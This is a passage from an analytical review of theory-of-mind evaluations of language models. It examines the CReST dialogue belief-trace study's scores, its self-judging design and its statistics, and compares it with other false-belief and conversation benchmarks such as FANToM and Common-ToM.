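| Misunderstood | 47.3% | 45.6% | 86.6% | 0% |

The large improvement with the maps in the top row comes entirely from cases where the two people agreed. With the maps, the model answered "yes" more often but was no better at recognising misunderstandings. Its overall accuracy was less than two points above that of a program that ignores the dialogue.

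Scoring only the misunderstandings would create the opposite problem, rewarding a model for answering "no". The model did best on them when it received blank images, because it then answered "no" to almost everything. Li and colleagues therefore also calculated F1 for "yes" and "no" separately and averaged the two. By this measure the model scored 67.1 with the maps, 59.1 with the dialogue alone and 40.7 with blank images. Always answering "yes" would score 41.9.

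A similar average over agreements and disagreements would suit the CReST traces. The SIGDIAL paper's definition of a contradiction would help researchers choose which turns to include, although it fails as a definition of an error. They could apply it to the answer key to find the moments when the searcher and the director hold opposing beliefs. The key records only changes in belief, so researchers would have to work out what each person still believes at every turn. They should also include turns where one partner is wrong about what the other believes.

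There may be few such turns. If they were as rare in the CReST dialogues as misunderstood references are in the Map Task (1.82%), the 1,142 utterances would contain about 21 of them, and one answer would change a model's accuracy on them by almost five percentage points. The faulty map should produce more, because a disagreement about a nonexistent blue box can last for several utterances. But those utterances all concern the same mistake, so a reliable score would need many more pairs of people, not just longer conversations.

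## What the models and the human readers scored

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz had three language models write traces of the six CReST dialogues: OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and an 8.5-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that they ran on their own hardware. Two students also wrote traces from the transcripts alone. According to the published scores, o3-mini and Gemma did better than the students, and Claude did far worse. But each model judged its own traces, and when Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked one dialogue by hand, they found that almost half of the discrepancies reported in the students' trace were not real. Without those false reports, the students did best on that dialogue.

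### The published scores

These are the totals for all 1,142 utterances:

| | o3-mini | Gemma | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief contradictions | 181 | 813 | 958 | 931 |
| False beliefs | 18 | 5 | 3 | 25 |
| Unsupported beliefs | 645 | 446 | 233 | 1,510 |
| Omissions | 394 | 1 | 383 | 930 |
| All discrepancies | 1,238 | 1,265 | 1,577 | 3,396 |
| Discrepancies per utterance | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.38 | 2.97 |
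| Mean score | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The score runs from 0 to 1, and fewer discrepancies per utterance give a higher score. The results vary a good deal from one dialogue to another:

| Dialogue | Utterances | o3-mini | Gemma | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | 0.917 | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.722 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 225 | 0.910 | 0.807 | 0.926 | 0.000 |
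| 4 | 162 | 0.770 | 0.939 | 0.978 | 0.229 |
| 5 | 241 | 0.871 | 0.916 | 0.590 | 0.168 |
| 6 | 194 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.585 | 0.197 |

The students had the highest score on Dialogues 3 and 4 and nearly matched the two leading models on Dialogue 1. Their mean is lower because of the other three dialogues. With so few dialogues, the gap between o3-mini's mean and theirs could easily be due to chance. A paired t-test on the scores in the table gives *p* ≈ 0.25, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

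### How the readers went wrong

Claude had more unsupported beliefs than the other three readers combined, which Kowalyshyn and Scheutz attribute to a tendency towards "overgeneralized or speculative reasoning". But Claude also had more omissions than the others combined, which speculation would not explain. Timing might explain them, because an entry made one utterance too early or too late counts as both an unsupported belief and an omission.

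Gemma's single omission is even stranger. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz interpret it as a sign of "overcommitment", a tendency to fill in fields rather than leave them unchanged. That tendency should also produce many entries that are not in the key, yet Gemma had fewer unsupported beliefs than o3-mini. To avoid both kinds of error, Gemma would have had to fill in almost exactly the same fields as the key while often getting the content wrong. It seems more likely that Gemma, which judged its own traces, missed omissions in them.

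The paper describes o3-mini as having the opposite tendency, "underspecification", because of its many omissions. That description only partly fits, since just over half of its discrepancies were unsupported beliefs. o3-mini stands out for rarely contradicting the key, with less than a quarter as many contradictions as any other reader.

The students added the fewest unsupported beliefs but contradicted the key most often. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz conclude that people are better than models at avoiding unjustified inferences. The evidence comes mainly from the first three dialogues, in which the students added only 25 unsupported beliefs. In the last three they added 208, or 0.35 per utterance, compared with Gemma's 0.39. Either the students or the judge must have done something differently in the later dialogues, but the published results don't show what.

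### Each model judged its own traces

In the SIGDIAL paper, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz explain that each model judged its own traces and that Claude judged the students' traces, though they sometimes describe the judge model as "separate".

This makes the scores very hard to interpret. If o3-mini reports few discrepancies in its own trace, the trace may be accurate, or o3-mini may be a lenient or careless judge. It may also misread an "okay" the same way both times and miss the error. Claude's poor score is ambiguous too, because a strict judge would find more fault with the same trace.

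The comparison between Claude and the students is the only one in the study that uses the same judge for both sides. Claude judged both sets of traces and found fewer discrepancies in the students' traces in every dialogue, with a total of 1,577 against 3,396 in its own. The numbers of contradictions were almost equal, so the students did better because they made fewer additions and omissions. This is reasonable evidence that the students understood the dialogues better than Claude did, or at least that their traces were closer to the key. There is no similar evidence comparing the students with o3-mini or Gemma.

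Having every model judge every trace would solve much of the problem. It would take 72 comparisons instead of 24, and would show whether other judges also rate Claude's traces poorly. Another solution is to have models answer in a fixed notation, as Zhu and colleagues did in the Lego study, so that no judge model is needed. But such a notation is harder to design for goals and second-order beliefs than for blocks.

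### Counting only the confirmed discrepancies

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judges' reports by hand for Dialogue 1, and give the results on their conference poster:

| Trace | Judge | Discrepancies reported | Confirmed by hand | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 | 52.4% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 186 | 147 | 79.0% |
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 | 87.6% |
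| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 | 72.5% |

The researchers concluded that the models did "a fairly good job" as judges and then used them for all six dialogues. That description fits o3-mini, but not Claude's work on the students' trace, where 89 of the 187 reports were wrong.

These errors change the ranking. Before the check, o3-mini had the fewest discrepancies on Dialogue 1, with Gemma and the students close behind. When only confirmed discrepancies are counted, the students have the fewest at 98, a third fewer than Gemma and 37% fewer than o3-mini, and Claude still has the most.

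Claude was also less accurate when judging the students than when judging itself. Wording may be part of the reason, since the students wrote more freely than the models, and the cardboard-box example in the judge's instructions may have led Claude to treat different descriptions of the same place as contradictions. Claude reported 127 contradictions and 60 other discrepancies in the students' trace. Since 89 of these reports were wrong, at least 29 of the reported contradictions were wrong.

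Nobody has checked the other five dialogues. If the judges were equally accurate on those, the students would have about 830 real discrepancies, Gemma 1,000, o3-mini 1,080 and Claude 2,460. These are rough estimates, because the students' traces of the last three dialogues have a very different mix of discrepancies from the first.

The recount also leaves out any discrepancies that the judges missed, because the hand check measured their precision but not their recall. A judge that reported one real discrepancy and missed a hundred others would have perfect precision. The students would lose their lead over Gemma on Dialogue 1 if Claude had missed at least 50 more real discrepancies in their trace than Gemma missed in its own. That seems unlikely, because Claude reported discrepancies readily and Gemma found few omissions, but only a full search of all four traces could rule it out.

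Kowalyshyn and Scheutz do not say how many people carried out the check or whether they knew who had written each trace. They also do not report the results by type of discrepancy, so readers cannot tell whether the judges were better at recognising omissions than contradictions.

### Spatial language and "uh"

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz conclude that the models have particular trouble with spatial reasoning and with disfluencies such as "uh" and "um". In another version of the abstract, they name "prosodic cues" instead of disfluencies. But a transcript leaves out most of the rhythm and melody of speech, so the models had hardly any such cues to misread.

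The paper supports this conclusion with three examples from Dialogue 1, only two of which contain errors. In one of those two, the director says that there is "uh" a cubicle on the searcher's right, and asks whether there is also a door straight ahead. The o3-mini trace gives him the goal to "confirm environment features to navigate accurately", which is not in the key. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest that the "uh" triggered this entry. But the director is asking the searcher to confirm what is around her, so o3-mini might well have written the same thing if he had spoken fluently. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz could have tested this by deleting the "uh" and running the model again.

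The other error comes about five seconds later, when somebody says "yes", presumably the searcher in reply. Gemma records a second-order belief that the searcher knows where the platform and the cubicle are. The key has no such entry, and Kowalyshyn and Scheutz present Gemma's answer as a failure to connect words to space. But the prompt's filing-cabinet example includes second-order beliefs about the cabinet after the same kind of "yes". Gemma may have been wrong to include the platform, but its entry about the cubicle seems to follow that example closely. The disagreement could as easily come from a mistake in the key as from one by Gemma.

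In the remaining example, someone says "okay so u:m" and Claude correctly records no change, so a disfluent utterance does not always cause an error.

The 783 discrepancies that Kowalyshyn and Scheutz confirmed in Dialogue 1 may include many better examples. They could sort these by whether the utterance contained a disfluency or a description of a place, and compare the error rates with those for other utterances. The comparison is essential because the CReST task is about finding things in rooms, so most errors would probably involve space even if the models had no special difficulty with it.

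Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026), in *Frame of Reference*, made this kind of comparison with two other sets of dialogues. In the Meetup dialogues, two people move through a grid of rooms and try to find each other, and each can see only their own room. In the Spot the Difference dialogues, two people have slightly different pictures and must work out what differs. The researchers wrote 400 questions about things that had come up earlier, divided equally into four kinds:

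- **Temporal** questions identify something by when it appeared, such as the second house someone visited.
- **Spatial** questions identify it by its position relative to something else.
- **Attributive** questions identify it by a property, such as its colour.
- **Inferred** questions depend on something that a speaker implied without stating it.

Spatial questions were not consistently the hardest. Gemma 2 27B, a larger relative of the model in the CReST study, answered 56% of them correctly for the Meetup dialogues, more than for any other kind of question. For Spot the Difference, it answered only 20% of spatial questions correctly, but did worse on inferred questions, at 12%. These results show that spatial difficulty depends on the task and should be measured, but they do not refute the claim about CReST, because there were only 50 questions of each kind for each set of dialogues and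 they were about objects rather than anyone's state of mind.

### Longer dialogues and the statistical test

The results only weakly support the claim that longer dialogues are harder. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz note that Dialogues 3 and 5, the two longest, have the most discrepancies. But the average across the four readers ranges only from 1.49 discrepancies per utterance in Dialogue 4 to 1.72 in Dialogue 5, and the students had one of their lowest rates on Dialogue 3.

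In one version of the paper, they also place the peak of unsupported beliefs in those two dialogues. Per utterance, however, both o3-mini and Claude had the most in Dialogue 4, the second shortest:

| Unsupported beliefs per utterance | Dialogue 3 | Dialogue 4 | Dialogue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.351 | 0.975 | 0.647 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.356 | 1.617 | 1.257 |
| Gemma | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.398 |
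| Students | 0.058 | 0.321 | 0.365 |

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used an analysis of variance to test whether the models differed by more than chance. This method compares how much group averages differ with how much observations vary within each group. The resulting ratio, *F*, is around 1 if the groups differ only by chance. *F* was 99.82 for the difference between models and 0.593 for the difference between utterances. In pairwise comparisons, Claude differed significantly from both o3-mini and Gemma, which did not differ significantly from each other. The test did not include the students.

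The test used only 519 of the 3,426 observations that three models and 1,142 utterances should give. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz say that they reduced the data to "matched observations across dialogues", but do not explain how. Since 519 is 3 × 173, and Dialogue 1 has 173 utterances, the test probably covers that dialogue alone. Matching utterances by their position in all six dialogues would give 441 observations (3 × 147), because the shortest dialogue has 147 utterances.

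The paper describes the test as a two-way analysis, which would consider models and utterances together, but the reported degrees of freedom fit two separate one-way tests. A proper two-way test, reconstructed from the published figures, would give *F* ≈ 97 for models and *F* ≈ 0.92 for utterances, which lead to the same conclusions.

The difference between models is therefore real, at least for one dialogue, but the test cannot establish whether it lies in their traces or in their judging. The result for utterances gives no sign that some caused more trouble than others for the models as a whole. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz take it to mean that errors do not depend on how far the dialogue has progressed, but the test treats each utterance as its own group and does not check for a trend over time. The result is also hard to reconcile with their statement on the poster that spatial ambiguity and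 disfluencies "systematically trigger errors", since the utterances containing them should then stand out. Claude's widely varying counts could be hiding a pattern in the other two models, so the test does not settle the matter.

### No separate scores for beliefs, goals and commitments

The study has no results for individual fields of the trace, so the published figures don't show whether the models were worse at second-order beliefs than at first-order ones, or whether they recognised commitments at all.

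Kowalyshyn and Scheutz write that the models show "surface-level" ability in second-order modelling, but they report no second-order score, which is a serious gap in a study of theory of mind. They also conclude that the models' traces are internally consistent, without reporting any measure of consistency. A trace that matches the key poorly can still be consistent, but establishing that would require checking whether its entries conflict. The judges compared the traces field by field, so a breakdown by field may need no new data.

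### The missing video condition

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge that a language model's answers can change when the same prompt is repeated, when its wording changes slightly, or when a company updates the model. They also acknowledge that three models and six dialogues are a small sample, which they chose partly to limit energy use. They identify Gemma only by its size, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

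The most important limitation Kowalyshyn and Scheutz mention is that the models worked from text alone, while the people who wrote the answer key had video. The study therefore cannot show how many of the models' discrepancies would disappear if the models could see the rooms. In the SIGDIAL paper, they explain that they left out models that can process images because mistakes in interpreting the images would have complicated the results. They suggest that a map or a description of the scene might reduce unsupported beliefs.

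Later work gives this idea some support. Mohapatra, Duca and colleagues (2026), in *Using Machine Mental Imagery for Representing Common Ground in Situated Dialogue*, had a system build up a record of each room as the Meetup dialogues went on, either as simple drawings or as written summaries. It then answered questions by looking things up in the record. These are its accuracy scores, along with those of two models that read the whole transcript at once:

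| Method | Temporal | Spatial | Attributive | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, whole transcript | 18% | 10% | 20% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B, whole transcript | 32% | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL, drawings | 50% | 24% | 44% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL, written summaries | 42% | 26% | 44% | 46% |

Keeping a record more than doubled Qwen3-VL's accuracy on every kind of question except inferred questions answered from summaries, where accuracy nearly doubled. On spatial questions, drawings were no better than summaries, and QwQ-32B scored highest by reading the transcript alone. Many of these questions are about how rooms connect, which separate drawings of each room do not show. The same problem could arise in CReST, where the searcher walks through six connected rooms. The drawings also included only what people had said, so they lacked the unspoken information that a video would supply.

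Real maps supply new information, but they can also mislead. In the Map Task study by Li and colleagues, the share of misunderstandings that Qwen3-VL-8B recognised fell from 47.3% to 25.5% when it was given only the follower's map, and to 37.2% when it was given only the giver's. Written lists of the landmarks on both maps had a similar effect, so the problem was not in reading the images. The model seems to have assumed that if a landmark was on a map, both people had it in mind. It also became more confident, including when it was wrong.

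A model given the searcher's video could make a similar mistake and assume that the director knew whatever the video showed. Video would probably improve the entries about the searcher's position but might worsen those about the director's beliefs. The effect could vary between models. Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller version of the same model, became less likely to assume agreement when Li and colleagues gave it both maps.

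### Newer models

o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 date from the first half of 2025, and AI companies have since released much more capable models. No published study appears to have repeated the CReST test with models from 2026. The scores above come from three older systems and are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

The closest test of newer models uses a different task and a different kind of answer key. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, had 25 pairs, each with a guide and a follower, do a version of the Map Task by text chat. The researchers paused the task three times to ask the participants briefly what they were thinking. Afterwards, the participants reviewed screenshots of all their actions, with their earlier answers as reminders. For each of the 2,987 actions, they chose labels for how clear the team's goal was, how well their partner had understood,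 and the reason for their own action.

The models had to predict a participant's next set of labels. They received the participant's profile, the actions so far and the participant's earlier labels. These are the results for pairs in which the guide could not see the follower's drawing, as in the original Map Task:

| What the participant reported | GPT-5.5, guide / follower | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, guide / follower | Share of the most common label, both roles |
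|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the team's goal | 35% / 68% | 45% / 68% | 57% |
| Partner's understanding | 36% / 70% | 45% / 71% | 60% |
| Reason for own action | 32% / 59% | 30% / 55% | 36% |

Both models were much better at predicting followers than guides. Chen and colleagues suggest that a follower's thinking stays close to the guide's instructions, whereas a guide plans the route and monitors the follower without putting much of this into words.

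As the last column shows, participants reported that their partner was "understood and aligned" about 60% of the time, so a program that always chose that label would be right about as often. Both models did worse than this for guides, although the comparison is approximate because Chen and colleagues do not give separate shares for guides and followers. Participants reported a misunderstanding for only about 3% of actions, so accuracy is again a poor measure of whether a model would notice one.

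These results cannot replace a new run on CReST. Chen and colleagues' published averages imply that this part of the test set contains only three pairs. The models also had to predict how someone would label their next action, which is harder than recording what an utterance has just revealed. There is no human score, so nobody knows whether a person reading the same chat could have done better than GPT-5.5.

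## What the test adds to a false-belief question, and what it loses

Language models now answer most ordinary false-belief questions correctly, so these questions no longer distinguish one good model from another. Team dialogue is harder, but difficulty alone doesn't make it a better test of theory of mind. A model may do badly because it can't work out what two people think, or because it can't follow directions around an office.

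### High scores on short stories

In 2023, Michal Kosinski gave false-belief stories to 11 language models. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the same share as six-year-old children do. The following year, James Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

Tomer Ullman disputed what such scores meant. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate, and several models got this right. Ullman made the bag transparent, and the models still answered "chocolate". But Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) note in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that people in a later experiment also did worse on altered stories like this one, though not as badly as the models.

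Most of these results no longer hold for newer models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on versions of the Sally–Anne story. The only mistake was Grok's answer to one second-order question. The paper also tested the models on new stories with seven kinds of alteration based on Ullman's, and they handled five of the seven.

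Every model failed on the other two kinds, though GPT-5 got some half marks. One kind again involved a transparent container. In the other, an object lay on top of something instead of inside it. Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and while he is away Lin moves it to a suitcase. Adu should see the flower as soon as he walks in, but Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models could not picture the scene. If so, the models misjudged what Adu could see, which is a question partly about objects and only partly about minds.

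A high score on false beliefs can also hide a bias. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, includes results for o3-mini on reworded Sally–Anne stories. In some of them the character is wrong about where the object is, and in others the character is right. The researchers varied how much reasoning the model did before it answered:

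| Reasoning effort | Character has a false belief | Character has a true belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini recognised nearly every false belief but also often attributed false beliefs to people whose beliefs were true. It would have scored almost full marks on a test made up only of false-belief questions. But a model with this bias would interpret team dialogue poorly, because people in it are right most of the time. More reasoning doesn't have this effect on every model. OpenAI's larger o1 model improved on true beliefs with more effort, from 37% to 49%.

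### Who heard what

Kim and colleagues had earlier moved from stories to conversations with *FANToM* (2023), a set of multi-person conversations written by language models. People join and leave while the others keep talking, so someone who comes back may have missed something. For a particular fact from the conversation, some questions ask what a participant believes about it, and others ask for a list of everyone who knows it. Under the strictest rule, a model passes only if it answers every question about that fact correctly. It therefore fails if one answer accounts for a participant's absence but another does not.

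In 2023, GPT-4 passed 12.3% of the FANToM sets and people passed 87.5%. In a 2026 rerun on a sample of 174 of the 870 sets, GPT-5.5 passed 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all passed more than 60%. Unlike the original study, the rerun also used a language model to grade the answers, so the comparison with 2023 is approximate. With 174 sets, chance could move GPT-5.5's score by about seven points either way, much less than the 20-point gap between it and the human score. AI companies have since released stronger models, but nobody appears to have published FANToM scores for them.

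Models did much better when they chose between two descriptions of a person's belief than when they had to list everyone who knew a fact. People did about equally well in every question format. Writing a trace is more like making the list, because nobody supplies the options. A model could therefore infer what the director believes and still fail to record it.

The models' mistakes would also lead to errors in a trace. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 treated a latecomer as knowing what the group had said before he arrived. In another, GPT-5.5 left someone off the list of people who knew a fact, although he had been present and heard a reply to it. A model that counts people as knowing something only after they explicitly confirm it would write "no change" for a searcher who listens without answering.

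Some of the model answers marked wrong are debatable. In one FANToM conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in later and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she was absent when he described it. A model answered that Collin believes she does know. If Collin has mistaken Nina for Elena, the model is right. The key follows a simple rule about who was present, which fails when characters mistake one person for another.

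### What a working conversation adds

A FANToM question points the reader to a person and a fact, but nothing in a CReST transcript marks the turn at which somebody's belief changes. Like a teammate listening in, the reader has to notice that the searcher's "okay" answered a different question from the one the director asked.

Beliefs in a real conversation change more than once. For example, the director sends the searcher to a blue box, she can't find it, he wonders whether she is in the right room, and they work out that his map is wrong. A question at the end would test only the last of these beliefs. The speakers also have goals and make commitments, which a question about where a marble is does not test.

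Natural speech also helps with a problem that Hu and colleagues describe. A child watching a puppet play sees the scene directly, but a model has to read a description, and readers tend to assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. A sentence such as "She cannot see what is inside the bag" therefore hints at the answer. In a search, the director and the searcher choose their words for each other, not to set or solve a puzzle about beliefs.

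Ma and colleagues gave three arguments for situated tests in 2023. They apply to CReST to different degrees:

- Situated tests can cover aspects of theory of mind that are hard to put into a story, such as differences in what people can see and the coordination of joint actions. CReST does contain these, although the model can only read about them.
- Researchers can design new scenarios that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. The CReST recordings date from 2010 or earlier, so a model may have seen the transcripts. It is less likely to have seen the traces, which Kowalyshyn and Scheutz created much later.
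- In a simulated environment, researchers can randomise the details to remove accidental clues to the answer. They can't do this with six recordings of real people.

Ma and colleagues also warn that careless design can leave shortcuts even in a simulated world. Real conversation lacks some of the clues found in artificial stories, but it has its own regularities.

Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024), in *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, built a set of questions called Common-ToM from four natural telephone conversations that other researchers had recorded for other purposes. Annotators had marked whether each speaker took a statement to be certainly true, possibly true or certainly untrue, and whether each speaker thought it was common ground.

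In one call, A asks, "And now are you not smoking?" and B replies, "No. I am smoking." Before the reply, A has no firm belief about whether B has given up. Afterwards, A believes that B has not, and B knows that A believes this. The researchers turned such changes into 7,374 yes/no questions about first-, second- and third-order beliefs. These are the scores for a conversation that they kept back for testing:

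| | All questions | First-order | Second-order | Third-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 50.4% | 50.3% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4 | 63.4% | 65.5% | 62.5% | 62.1% |
| Program that records beliefs first | 71.0% | 70.4% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| People | 80.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

The human scores are rough because they come from two graduate students and only 60 questions. GPT-4 is also an old model. The program in the third row first predicted each speaker's beliefs and then used rules to answer the questions. Soubki and colleagues conclude that writing beliefs down helps, which would count in favor of traces. But the program used the same rules that had produced the answer key, an advantage that GPT-4 and the students lacked.

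Common-ToM uses natural language, as CReST does, but its questions still specify which statement and moment to consider. The model also gets five utterances from after that moment. Someone keeping a running record gets neither of these aids.

### Most beliefs are shared

In a false-belief story, what a character believes differs from what is true, so anyone who points to the marble's real location gets the answer wrong. In team dialogue, belief and truth mostly match, because teammates tell each other the truth and usually understand it.

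When Soubki and colleagues wrote their questions, they found that in most cases both speakers were certain that a statement was true and took it to be common ground. They considered these cases uninteresting and kept only 10% of them. Misunderstandings were also rare in the Map Task, at under 2% of references, even though its designers deliberately made the two maps differ. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz kept every utterance of their six dialogues, so their scores probably depend mostly on shared beliefs.

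Suppose a dialogue has 100 turns, and after each one a reader has to state what the director and the searcher each believe about a particular box. An answer counts only if it is right for both people. The two agree at 95 turns and disagree at five. One reader works out the facts and gives them as both people's beliefs. Another thinks about each person separately but sometimes makes mistakes.

| Reader | Beliefs the same (95 turns) | Beliefs different (5 turns) | All 100 turns | Average of the two groups |
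|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the facts under both names | 95 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 95% | 50% |
| Thinks about each person | 87 right (92%) | 4 right (80%) | 91% | 86% |

The copier wins on total score even though it ignores what either person thinks. Even a perfect reader could beat it by only five points. Scoring each person's belief separately raises the copier's score to 195 of 200, or 97.5%, because one partner is usually right when the two disagree about a fact. Averaging the scores for the two groups of turns reverses the ranking, but that average depends heavily on five turns.

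Copying does take some skill, because the reader has to work out the facts from the conversation. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's key also has more fields than this example, including goals and commitments, where copying helps less. Nobody has measured how a copying program would score on CReST.

The transcript makes copying more effective. In the Sally-Anne story, the storyteller tells the reader that Anne has moved the marble, which Sally doesn't know. But in CReST, the reader learns about a green box only when the searcher mentions it, and the director hears about it at the same moment. The transcript of a two-person phone call includes nothing that one partner told somebody else without the other's knowledge. FANToM avoids this difficulty by having people leave the conversation.

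Researchers could restore some of the difference without making new recordings by including in the transcript the moment when the experimenter tells the director about the pink boxes. The searcher can't hear this, so the reader would know about the new task before she did, and would have to treat her as unaware of it until the director told her. This would be a natural version of the Sally–Anne story, in which the searcher misses a change of goal instead of the moving of a marble.

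De Haan and colleagues cite two requirements that François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed in 2020 for a theory-of-mind task. The other person's mental state must differ from one's own, and the task must not be solvable by a simpler process. Turns where everyone agrees on the facts usually fail both. They are still useful as controls because they would reveal a reader that tends to find false beliefs where there are none, as o3-mini did at high reasoning effort.

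Getting an agreed fact right can also take some theory of mind if the reader has to bring about the agreement. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models move objects and send characters from room to room until the characters held particular beliefs. To give a character a true belief, a model had to make sure the character saw the right event. Both models and people still found false beliefs harder to produce, because they also had to stop the character from seeing the truth. A CReST reader doesn't have to arrange anything, so it is easier to get an agreed fact right by accident.

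### Other reasons for a wrong answer

Most entries in a CReST trace involve space. A reader may understand that the director has lost track of the searcher but still get the entry wrong by placing the searcher in the wrong room.

Ma and colleagues controlled for this kind of error in their pilot study. Models read descriptions of characters moving around a grid of rooms and answered questions about what the characters believed, wanted or felt. In a further task, the models only had to say which object was closest at the end of a path. GPT-4 got 83% of these answers right without a worked example and 95% with one, so it could usually follow the movements. The equivalent in CReST would be to ask the model where the searcher really is, then look separately at its belief entries for the turns where it got this right.

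The transcripts are also hard to read because they preserve hesitations, half-finished words and lengthened sounds, so that "room with" becomes "roo:m wi:th". People can imagine how this sounded, but a model may not have learned the convention. Giving the same models a tidied copy would show how much of the difficulty comes from the notation, although tidying would also remove some evidence, since a long "u:m" before an answer can be a sign of doubt.

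The form also makes the test harder, because a model has to fit each update into nine fields and a short list of verbs, and decide whether the belief is new. It might correctly answer "Does the director know that the box is missing?" and still leave the field at "no change", either because none of the verbs suits a missing box or because it treats the fact as already recorded.

Finally, the amount a model writes affects its CReST score, which may partly explain Claude Sonnet 4's poor result. The Sally–Anne question has a one-word answer, so verbosity doesn't affect the score there.

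False-belief stories have similar problems, as the transparent bag shows. Hu and colleagues call these extra requirements auxiliary demands and recommend testing them separately. Separate testing is easier with stories, because a researcher can write two versions that differ in one detail. The team dialogues date from 2010, and researchers can't recreate them with the same director giving the same instructions but with a correct map.

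### Matching the answer or the computation

Suppose that a model wrote a perfect trace. People would still disagree about whether it had theory of mind, and Hu and colleagues think that this is because they use the term for two different things. A person observes an action, *A*, and infers a mental state, *M*, by some computation, *f*:

*f*(*A*) = *M*

A model does the same with its own computation, *f*′, and produces *M*′. Researchers can ask whether the model gives the same answer as a person (*M*′ = *M*) or whether it reaches its answer in the same way (*f*′ = *f*). Hu and colleagues compare this to multiplication. A program that looks up products in a long table gives the same answers as someone who can multiply, except for pairs of numbers that aren't in the table.

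They argue that researchers should aim for the second kind of match. They also warn of "training away", where a company can add each published failure to a model's training, and the model will then pass that item without having learned anything general. So they recommend testing models that stay fixed and that anyone can inspect.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's score measures the first kind of match, since it compares entries with entries. A trace requires far more answers than a single question, which makes them harder to memorise. But thousands of correct entries are weak evidence about the computation if a simple copying rule would produce most of them. The few turns at which the partners disagree are more informative, because copying gives different answers there from tracking each person.

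For some purposes, a match in answers alone is enough. A rescue team that wants software to flag misunderstandings needs the warnings to be correct, however the software produces them. The computation still matters indirectly, because a shortcut that works in an office with coloured boxes may fail in a collapsed building.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside models, mainly the mid-sized open model Qwen2.5-14B, to see how they answer false-belief questions. They found a group of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared when the question was about an outdated photograph instead of a person's belief, and in tasks that used no natural language.

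The models therefore seem to rely partly on a general method for noticing that something is out of date. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have a method specific to beliefs. A general method is still much better than copying, because a model could in principle use it to recognise that the director's picture of the room is out of date. It would help less with a commitment, which can't be compared with the current state of the world in the same way.

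### Whether the two tests measure different things

If team dialogue measures something that false-belief questions miss, then some models should do well on one and badly on the other, for reasons that have to do with minds. A fair comparison has to change one thing at a time, because a CReST trace differs from the Sally–Anne question in both the material and the form of the answer:

| | Answer set questions | Write down everyone's beliefs |
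|---|---|---|
| Short story | Sally–Anne | OmniToM |
| Conversation | FANToM, Common-ToM | CReST traces |

The best evidence so far concerns the top row. Bawatneh and colleagues, who created OmniToM, compared how well nine models listed the beliefs of characters in stories with how well they answered questions about the same stories. The two rankings differed, and Google's Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last at answering questions.

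However, Gemma accounts for much of the difference between the two rankings. Their correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.40 for all nine models and 0.81 without Gemma, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Gemma did worse on the questions than models less than a third of its size, possibly because it had trouble with the question format rather than with theory of mind. The evidence that the two forms of answer measure different abilities is therefore weak.

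The individual mistakes are more persuasive. Bawatneh and colleagues found cases where a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was absent. All the models were also better at listing the facts of a story than at listing what each character believed. A copying strategy would produce this weakness, which the questions alone had not revealed.

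Slater and colleagues made a closer comparison in a different setting. For each task in which a model had to create beliefs by moving people and objects, they wrote a matching set of questions. These are GPT-5's results on the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

| | All questions right | At least one question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Created the beliefs | 276 | 74 |
| Failed to create them | 62 | 28 |

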